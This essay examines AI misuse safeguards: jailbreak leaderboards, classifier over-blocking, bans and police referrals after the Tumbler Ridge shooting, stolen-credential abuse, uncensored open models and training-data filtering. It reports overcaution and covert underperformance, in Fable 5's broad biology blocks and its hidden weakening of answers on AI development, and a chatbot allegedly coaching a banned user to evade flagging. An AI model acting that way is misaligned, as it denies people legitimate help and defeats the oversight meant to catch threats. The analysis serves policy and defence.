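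The best independent comparison comes from FAR.AI, which ran 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations of public techniques against each of four models in July 2026. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biology or cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal bypasses for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 on the other two models without finding one.

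These results show that a company can block the known attacks if it makes the effort, but not that Fable 5 is secure, because FAR.AI deliberately used basic methods. Within a week of the results, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that somebody had found a universal bypass that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had passed. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

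Anthropic's most quoted figure, that the new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts, is narrower than any of these because it applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic measured the figure itself, and says that in the remaining cases the model may provide information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Like OpenAI's rerun of the GAO prompts, the figure is good evidence that a known problem was fixed, but not that the safeguards will resist new techniques.

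### What over-blocking does to users

The repair made Fable 5 less useful for some programmers. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it hasn't said how many more. The company said many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad even before the repair. Business customers also lose some privacy, because Anthropic keeps their data from models of this class for 30 days to help it detect bypasses.

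To study how people react to such filters, Lan Gao and colleagues at the University of Chicago read the policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation. According to a summary by the UChicago Data Science Institute, users generally thought the tools blocked obviously malicious content well, but novelists couldn't write violent scenes in historical or fantasy stories, and artists found that ambiguous words triggered a block. The same request could succeed one day and fail another, and the explanations for blocks were often too generic to help. One user was "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings" and had stopped using a tool.

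People are more likely to post about a block that annoyed them than about a request that went through, so the study can't show how often over-blocking happens. It does show that over-blocking leads some people to give up on a tool or avoid subjects that might trigger the filter. Refusal rates don't capture these effects because the company can't count requests that people never make.

The researchers recommend clearer explanations, a way to appeal, and warnings instead of blocks where possible. A warning would suit a request for a violent scene in a novel, where a mistake does little harm, but not a request for an exploit. For requests like the latter, Fable 5's visible switch to a weaker model seems a good compromise, since the user still gets an answer and knows which model wrote it.

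At launch, however, Fable 5 had one limit that users couldn't see. Anthropic had designed it to give weaker answers when it detected requests related to cutting-edge AI development. The company disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". By the next day Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the limit visible.

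Hiding a block makes it harder for attackers to learn from it, but it harms people with legitimate work more than a visible block does. A researcher who doesn't know that an answer was deliberately weakened may build on it for weeks, whereas a refusal would have let them switch to another tool. Anthropic's hidden block applied to 0.03% of traffic, but it gave all users reason to wonder whether a poor answer was an ordinary error or a deliberate one.

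The limit on biology queries, by contrast, was visible but extremely broad. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that at launch the company blocked almost all biology queries, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, and sent them to a weaker model. On 7 August it introduced a retrained classifier that sent about 85% fewer biology queries to the weaker model in its tests. If the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, as Anthropic says, most of the earlier biology blocks were unnecessary.

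Anthropic argues that it would otherwise have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months. This is fairly convincing, because someone who got the older model for one biology question was no worse off than before the launch and could use Fable 5 for everything else. The argument weakens with time, though, because a company that has already released its product is under less pressure to narrow the filter.

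Better classifiers may not help professional biologists much, because a vaccine researcher and someone developing a weapon can ask the same question about a virus. In August Fable 5 still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that it wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's answer is to give verified researchers separate access with looser safeguards, which protects the public only if the company knows who is using each account.

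## Banned users who return and customers whose access is stolen

Providers often don't know who is using an account. A Canadian teenager whom OpenAI had banned from ChatGPT opened a second account, and in February 2026 she killed eight people. In an earlier case, according to Microsoft, a group used stolen credentials to make forbidden images through paying customers' accounts. Bans, police reports and special access for trusted researchers apply to a person rather than a request, so they fail if the provider misidentifies that person.

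### The two Tumbler Ridge accounts

OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar from ChatGPT in June 2025. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. After an automated system detected the account, human reviewers concluded that its owner had broken the usage policy. They didn't refer her to the police because they didn't find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral. The company contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, as the force confirmed in Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT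 activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026).

Some OpenAI employees apparently disagreed with the decision. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged managers to warn the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*. People suing OpenAI claim that two reviewers saw a credible threat and recommended contacting Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). Their claim could be true even if OpenAI followed its rules, because a threat can be credible without being imminent.

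Van Rootselaar created her second account after the ban, according to the US judge handling the lawsuits. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it failed to detect her. O'Leary writes that OpenAI discovered the account after Van Rootselaar was publicly named as the attacker, and then told the police. O'Leary doesn't explain how Van Rootselaar got past the system. If her name was enough to find the account, a more thorough search in 2025 might have found it too.

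The ban may hardly have interrupted her use of ChatGPT. OpenAI told the court that she averaged about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025, and about three a day from November. The first period includes several months after the ban, so she probably returned quickly if the figures cover both accounts. OpenAI cited the later decline in its defence, along with the fact that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

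*Mother Jones* reported that OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter for discussing an attack on a well-known shopping mall. It also reported that ChatGPT advised her on her second account how to avoid being flagged again, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. If so, the model undermined the monitoring meant to bring her back to a reviewer's attention, and better detection of returning users would have fixed only part of the problem. The full logs should make this clearer. A U.S. judge ordered their release with narrow redactions on 3 December, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

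### What OpenAI and Canada have changed

OpenAI has loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company reports them. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. O'Leary also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks on how sensitive the automated systems are to signs of violence.

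She writes that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. This is weak evidence that the new criteria are good, because the company said this knowing what Van Rootselaar had done. Criteria broad enough to cover Van Rootselaar's account might also cover the accounts of thousands of people who would never hurt anyone. Solomon's office says OpenAI has since reviewed past cases. The number of old accounts it would now refer would show how much broader the new criteria are.

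OpenAI also didn't tell Global News exactly when the new criteria took effect, though O'Leary says work on them began "several months" before her letter. If the criteria were in force before the shooting, the company could have applied them to accounts it had already banned.

Canada has mostly relied on pressure so far. Solomon summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute is reviewing the company's practices. In September his office said it would be "premature" to call OpenAI's changes sufficient.

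Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026, and it was still before Parliament in late September. The bill would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content, take emergency measures in a crisis and publish safety plans. A new commission would enforce the rules. The government's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* page doesn't list a duty to report users to the police. The bill therefore addresses what ChatGPT allegedly told Van Rootselaar more than OpenAI's decision not to report her.

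British Columbia's attorney general at the time, Niki Sharma, went further and asked for Criminal Code changes that would make AI companies accountable. The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies to technology companies. Robert Diab, a law professor, agrees that the code needs no changes, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). He expects the bill to make such cases easier to argue because it would give the companies defined legal duties.

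The province also sued OpenAI in California in September, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is possible, but nobody knows what the police would have found or done with seven months' notice.

In November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss 41 lawsuits over the shooting. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police, partly because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. California therapists can have a duty to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI differs from a therapist, who knows each patient, because it has 900 million weekly users and reads almost none of their conversations. That difference is a weaker argument against a duty to warn in Van Rootselaar's case, because OpenAI's reviewers had read some of her conversations.

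### When to call the police

OpenAI said it doesn't report more people because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and reports raise privacy concerns, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). Both are good reasons, because most reports under a loose reporting rule would probably concern people who weren't planning anything.

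Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in a million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, or 900 people, is planning a serious attack. If a screening system detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of everyone else, it flags 810 attackers and about 90,000 others. Even if human reviewers then cleared 90% of the others but no attackers, the company would still report about 11 harmless people for each attacker.

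Whether that ratio is acceptable depends on what the police do with a report. A records check or a conversation with a trained officer seems justified by the chance to stop a school shooting. Sending armed officers to 11 innocent people's homes doesn't, especially when some of those people are in a mental health crisis.

Reporting could also discourage people from asking for help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot because they can't face telling a person, and they might stop if they fear the police. People who are serious about an attack might stop mentioning it. No one knows how common either reaction would be.

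Users can't count on the law to keep their chats confidential. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the judge found OpenAI hadn't shown that the Stored Communications Act, a US law restricting the disclosure of electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. She didn't need to decide that the Act could never apply. Meanwhile, four Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had violated privacy laws, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*.

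The strongest argument for reporting more users to the police is that the police can combine information no single company has. Van Rootselaar had also posted on other websites about psychotic breaks and an interest in mass shooters. A reviewer at OpenAI who saw only her chats had less information than an officer who could look at those posts and check for firearms or earlier incidents.

OpenAI's old rule therefore seems too strict because it required a threat to be imminent. If trained reviewers find a threat credible, a plan for next month deserves a check as much as a plan for tomorrow. The report should go to a specialist police unit that can look into it before sending anyone to the user's home. If reviewers don't find the threat credible, the chatbot should refuse to discuss the violence and encourage the user to get help.

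The public also needs some way to check the company's threshold for reporting users to the police. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, argues that a rule to report every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police, but that nobody can judge a threshold only the company sees. Sharma said that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the province, although the RCMP said that every company had complied with requests from the RCMP itself. A provider could publish how many users it reports and how many of those reports the police pursue. A regulator could inspect a sample of the cases that fell just below the threshold.

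### Stolen credentials and Storm-2139

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service lets companies use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft discovered misuse of the service in July 2024 and sued ten unidentified people over it in a Virginia federal court that December. It calls the network behind the misuse Storm-2139.

Microsoft alleges in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) that members of the network collected customers' credentials exposed in public sources and used them to get into the accounts. Some members built tools to bypass the safeguards, and others sold access with instructions. The buyers made sexual images, including intimate images of celebrities who hadn't consented. According to teiss, the group may also have targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google.

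The court granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

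Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), a page that tracks the case, shows no final judgment, so Microsoft's claims remain allegations. It isn't known whether the referrals led to charges.

Microsoft says the seizure disrupted the group and created a "powerful deterrent". Members started blaming each other, and some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. This is good evidence that the lawsuit worried them, but Microsoft gives no figures for misuse before and after the seizure. A US civil judgment may also be hard to enforce against someone in Iran.

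Bans work badly against misuse of stolen accounts. Closing the account also cuts off the customer, who may be running a business on it, and the thief can switch to another stolen account. The provider instead has to revoke the stolen credentials and issue new ones to the customer. It can also watch for abrupt changes in use, such as an accounting firm that starts generating pictures of celebrities. Customers bear some responsibility if they leave their credentials where anyone can find them.

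A filter on the images themselves applies no matter who requests them. Storm-2139 had to get past Microsoft's filters as well as its account checks, and Microsoft says this took deliberate effort. If Microsoft had loosened its filters for every customer in good standing, the stolen accounts would have been more useful to the group.

### What bans do to organised groups

OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes bans on scammers and covert propaganda networks. One group, probably in Cambodia, ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men and was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. It used ChatGPT to write advertisements and translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and OpenAI's API to automate some of the conversations with victims. OpenAI banned the group's ChatGPT accounts and its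 API account. Switching the automated conversations to another company's model would probably take the group only a little work.

In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, and OpenAI banned the account too late to stop it.

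The user's other reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the group's own computers. OpenAI couldn't confirm all of this, but found online activity that matched some of it. A group like this can use ChatGPT as one of several tools, and so can a much smaller operation. A propagandist probably based in Russia used ChatGPT to write articles about Africa and apparently used Google's Gemini for images. OpenAI began investigating that account after a lead from Meta, which banned the Facebook pages that carried the content.

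ChatGPT had refused to help with the campaign against Takaichi, but the campaign mostly failed for other reasons. OpenAI found that most of the posts got no response from real people, and the user reported that social media companies had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Distribution also mattered more than writing in a Russian operation. Its operator produced seven posts from a single prompt, and six appeared on X. One got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. Closing the large account would have hurt the operation far more than closing the ChatGPT account used to write the post.

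Bans can also deprive the provider of information. OpenAI found out that the Takaichi campaign had gone ahead, but only because the user could still log in after the refusal. Leaving an account open to gather evidence is reasonable when the model refuses the harmful requests and the group can easily go elsewhere. It is much harder to defend when the model might give real help with violence, as in GAO's covert test, where one company suspended an account only after the testing had ended.

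OpenAI's report covers only groups the company caught, and it doesn't give the number that came back. Bans probably stop some casual offenders and make scams more expensive to run. They are unlikely to stop a state agency with hundreds of staff and its own models, but the provider can help other companies remove the agency's fake accounts by sharing what it learned.

### Access for verified users

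Companies can ban suspicious users, and they can also give trusted users more access than the public gets. Anthropic does this for the organisations that use Mythos 5 and plans to do it for verified biologists. OpenAI does it for the few testers of Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

This makes sense statistically, because a larger share of blocks are mistakes when harmful requests are rarer. Harmful requests should be rarer among verified researchers than among the general public, so a strict filter would mostly obstruct the researchers' work.

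When OpenAI introduced identity checks for some of its API models in 2025, it asked for a government ID and let each ID verify only one organisation every 90 days. A check like this makes it harder for a banned user to return, because a new ID is harder to get than a new email address. But it doesn't establish that someone is a competent virologist or has an honest reason to study a dangerous virus. Establishing that is harder, because the provider would also have to confirm the person's employer, ask about the project, and perhaps check that the laboratory has its own safety rules.

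The checks also have to cover whatever fact the rule depends on. For example, when the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company had no quick way to check users' nationality.

Users give up some privacy when they verify their identity. The provider, or a contractor, may hold a copy of a passport alongside a record of sensitive research questions, and a leak could expose both. Anthropic stores business customers' data for 30 days, which could also be a problem for a company with confidential drug research. A provider can reduce the risk by deleting the identity document once it has confirmed who the person is, and by storing the result of the check separately from the conversations.

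Some legitimate researchers will also fail the checks or never apply. A large university can vouch for its staff, but an independent security researcher may have no employer to do so, and a scientist may live in a country that the provider doesn't serve. Some security researchers have good reasons to work under a pseudonym. A company that chooses who gets access to its model can also leave out its critics, perhaps without meaning to. Professional bodies could vouch for individuals, and rejected applicants should get a reason and a chance to appeal.

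Stolen credentials are a more serious problem when the account belongs to a verified user, such as a laboratory, because the provider applies its loosest filters to whoever logs in. Providers should therefore regularly confirm who is using such an account, not just at sign-up, and open only the subjects that person needs. A vaccine researcher doesn't need help with software exploits, for example, so the provider should keep that subject blocked on her account in case it is stolen.

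## Downloadable models whose filters anyone can remove

Account checks, bans and special access for trusted researchers only work if the provider runs the model. Once someone downloads an open-weight model, the provider can't see their requests or cut off their access, and the user can remove the safeguards. The main danger with Whisper, the speech model that hospitals used, was accidental harm. The stakes are higher when someone deliberately uses a downloaded model to make fake nude pictures of a classmate or break into a company's network.

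### How the safeguards pass to the user

Users can't switch off a filter that runs on the provider's servers, but the filter that comes with a downloaded model is a piece of software they can choose not to run.

Refusals are part of the model itself, but anyone who has the model's files can remove them with a little extra training. Refusal training in open-weight models is "often easily reversible", according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Users can also weaken a safeguard by accident, for example when a company trains a model on its own harmless documents.

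A licence is the only safeguard that users can't remove from a downloadable model, though they can ignore it. Stable Diffusion, an image model released in August 2022 by the company Stability AI and its partners, had a filter and a licence that restricted its use. The filter compared each finished picture with a list of mostly sexual concepts and returned a black image if the match was too close. Users could run the model without the filter. The licence allowed commercial use but prohibited harassing people and exploiting minors, among other things. Anyone who shared a modified version had to pass on the same restrictions.

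A licence like this is a usage policy without any monitoring. It may influence a company with a reputation to protect, because a breach could become public and lead to a lawsuit, but it does little to stop an anonymous person who makes pictures at home. Use-restricting licences have nevertheless spread. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, found that models with acceptable-use policies were replacing those with unrestricted licences. The download data suggest that more people are agreeing to such terms but do not show whether they comply.

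### Models made to imitate real people

People began sharing modified versions of Stable Diffusion soon after its release. To measure how many of these imitate real people, the Oxford researchers Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt collected the records of every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image models, for *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025). They found 34,439 models, with almost 15 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

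Making one takes little effort. Many creators said they had used as few as 20 photographs of the person. Some of the subjects were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The researchers then examined 15,349 of the more popular versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open image model, on Civitai and Hugging Face. Based on names and descriptions, they judged that 29% of the Flux versions and 7% of the Stable Diffusion versions were meant to imitate an identifiable person. About 96% of those people were women, and none of the descriptions the researchers examined mentioned consent.

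For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't generate any pictures, so they could only infer what the models were for. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models also had the tag "sexy", but creators had a reason to hide sexual purposes from the site. Each download could have led to no pictures or thousands. The total also excludes privately shared models.

Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents, yet the researchers found almost 200 models there that imitated real people. Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, but its rule covered pictures on the site, not what a model could produce after download. A creator could therefore comply by advertising a model with ordinary portraits. Hawkins and colleagues write in their summary that the models violated the sites' terms. That seems too strong for Civitai, since they later show that its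 wording left this gap.

Civitai did much better at enforcing its ban on photorealistic depictions of minors, and the researchers found no models made to produce them. Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse material, and that it removed about five to ten a month. The site could evidently enforce a rule when it chose to look for violations. In May 2025 it banned all models of real people. The ban makes these models harder to find, but people who have already downloaded one can still use and share it.

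### Models altered to stop refusing

There is a similar market for text models modified to no longer refuse requests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 of these "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. The number of new ones each month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of them under its content policy, with a notice on each flagged model's page that the model was not for all audiences.

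The newest count comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the security company 10a Labs (2026). The company searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. It counted 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. Producers published about 89 originals a month until a tool automated the alterations in November 2025, and about 338 a month after that.

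Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The company also counted pages on the site, and several pages can hold the same model. Its figures can't be compared directly with the 2025 count because the two teams used different search methods and periods.

Altered models don't always comply with unsafe requests. 10a Labs cites an earlier study by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74% of them. Many people who download altered models probably want to write erotic fiction or just dislike being refused. But 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects built on altered models and classed 25% as explicitly malicious, such as those designed for fraud or hacking. It considered the rest ambiguous.

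Taking down an original does little once other people have copied it. On average, people had repackaged each original 2.4 times, often under other accounts and sometimes on other sites. One account that had published 936 repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face after the count, but 10a Labs says copies are still circulating.

A hosting site could reduce the supply by targeting the redistributors, because three accounts published 52% of the repackaged copies. But one of these accounts has more than 26,000 models, only a small share of them altered. The site would have to remove the altered models individually, or close the account and lose thousands of harmless ones. Other redistributors could also take over, since the original producers publish their work openly.

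### The case for releasing models anyway

Some advantages of open models come from the same lack of control that makes misuse possible. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' data to an AI company. Users can adapt the model to their own work, and the provider can't change or withdraw it without notice. Researchers can study the model's inner workings, which some safety research requires. AISI lists all these benefits, and its staff use open models for such research.

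Open models also put pressure on prices. In AISI's tests, one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The institute estimated that the same amount of text would cost $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper models didn't always get as far in the attack, but a small business with a simple task may not need the most capable model.

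Security workers also want downloadable models to defend against attacks. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Open models also help honest programmers whose work keeps triggering a closed model's filter.

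Papadatos, quoted in the same article, calls Delangue's claim overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. This seems right about hospitals, which often run old software and can't easily switch it off for repairs. A large technology company can respond much faster, so the balance between attack and defence probably varies with the target.

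The most serious objection to publishing a model's files is that nobody can recall them afterward. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone within hours of a government order. If it had published the model's files, it could have switched off only the copies on its own servers.

These objections matter little unless a model could help someone do serious harm, such as causing mass deaths. Decisions about release should therefore depend on which abilities are too dangerous to make public. Governments don't yet seem to consider this consistently. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks covers certain closed models but apparently not open ones.

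### How long a block on a closed model buys

A provider that blocks a dangerous ability in a closed model withholds it only until an open model has it too. One way to estimate this delay is to check how long ago the best closed models scored as well as today's best open one. The research organisation Epoch AI did this in May 2026 with an index that combines many tests of AI ability. It found that open models had trailed by four months on average since January. Its previous estimate, in October 2025, was three months.

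AISI tested only cybersecurity. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. It also had them attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and one released almost seven months earlier on the simulated network. In 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

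Other measurements are broadly similar. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities matched those of a closed model from February 2026, but that its overall abilities matched those of one from December 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the cyber gap at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch and the institute use different tests, so the gap hasn't necessarily widened.

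The testers behind all these estimates run every model in the same simple set-up, but a model may do better in the software its developers trained it to use. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out this weakness in the work of Epoch and CAISI. AISI likewise says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open model would match the cyber abilities of Fable 5, released in June 2026, between October 2026 and January 2027. It might take longer. AISI warns that its results don't predict how soon open models will match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. But open models can already do some of what Fable 5's filter is meant to block. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits,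 for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

A delay of a few months still helps if defenders spend it repairing their systems. It helps less against biological weapons, since a country can't develop and stockpile a vaccine as quickly as a company can install an update. The cyber results also don't show how far open models trail in biology.

The delay can be longer for people who want to run a model at home, because the best open models need expensive hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. People who don't want to wait can rent more powerful computers, though this may leave a record.

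When an open model can do a task as well as a closed one, the closed model's provider has less reason to block that task. The block would still stop careless attackers who use whatever is most convenient, but it would mostly hinder honest users. This doesn't apply to every safeguard. A teenager in distress talks to ChatGPT because it is on their phone, so ChatGPT's protections for them are just as valuable when open models can hold the same conversation.

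### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A provider can also act before release by preventing the model from learning the dangerous material. This is the "design" step of the safety hierarchy, and it leaves no hidden knowledge for a user to unlock. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. The team, mainly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They are small compared with the leading models.

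The researchers first used a keyword list to pick out documents that might concern dangerous biology. The strictest version of their filter removed all of these documents, which made up 8% to 9% of the total. A milder version used a classifier in the last stage of training to put harmless documents back. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The researchers then tested the models with questions on fairly harmless biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They had to remove many questions from the standard multiple-choice test because a model could score 46% by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. On a harder version, where the model couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did about as well as chance, but they matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

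The researchers tried to restore the filtered knowledge by retraining the models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant text, in 10,000 steps. The main result was that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models whose safeguards had been added after training. Retraining on unrelated text quickly undid the safeguards added after training, but it didn't restore the filtered knowledge at all.

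A filtered model can still use a fact it never learned if the user supplies a document containing it. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models did well on questions that came with the relevant passage. Adding a second safeguard after training helped, but every combination of safeguards failed when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the passage. They argue that a person who can find the document could also read it without a model. This is partly true, but a model can explain a document that the person doesn't understand.

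Filtering training data also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Models trained without toxic text don't reliably avoid producing it, perhaps because it doesn't depend on rare facts. Filtering wouldn't have prevented the models on Civitai either, because even if a private person's photographs are left out of the training data, a user can train the model on 20 of them later.

The experiment doesn't show how filtering would work in a leading model. The researchers' models were weak, weren't trained as chatbots, and answered test questions instead of helping with a project. A more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology it did learn.

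### How much it costs to undo the filtering

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps of retraining is not much. They expect the main obstacle to be obtaining the text to train on. Other researchers spent more than $200,000 creating the dataset used in the study and its test questions, and a truly dangerous collection would require rarer expertise.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard costs under $100 in computing for someone who already has suitable text. They also trained protein models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data, and found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models. In one test, the largest filtered model gained 36% of the improvement on viral proteins that a larger size normally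 brings, and 99% of the improvement on other proteins.

Retraining on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability. It cost more for larger models, but at most about $80 even for the largest, which had 3 billion parameters. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) had already raised doubts about filtering in this field. It found that the internal signals of one filtered biology model could still be used to predict some of what the filter was meant to exclude, about as well as a model trained without filtering.

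The results for language and protein models are compatible. Filtering makes a dangerous ability hard to restore without the right data but easy with it, so it protects better against a lone novice than against a well-equipped laboratory. But if one skilled person restored the knowledge and shared the result, novices could download it as easily as they download models that no longer refuse.

Researchers are trying to make it harder to retrain a model on knowledge its developers left out. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered a subject out of the training data and also trained the model to do badly on that subject while it learned everything else. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for harmful knowledge. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much retraining text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model with filtering alone did. If the computing cost rose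 in proportion, a $50 job would become a $1,000 one, which might put off a curious teenager but not a criminal group. Collecting 20 times as much specialised text could be a bigger obstacle, unless the attacker can reuse the same text.

A provider should therefore routinely filter an open model's training data, because filtering takes little compute and the provider can't add it after release. It shouldn't treat filtering as proof that a very dangerous model is safe to publish. Filtering could also help providers of closed models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without the dangerous knowledge and letting it consult a restricted library only when it works for trusted users. Anyone who bypassed the public version's safeguards would then reach a model that had never learned the material, though the provider would need to protect the library well against the use of stolen accounts.
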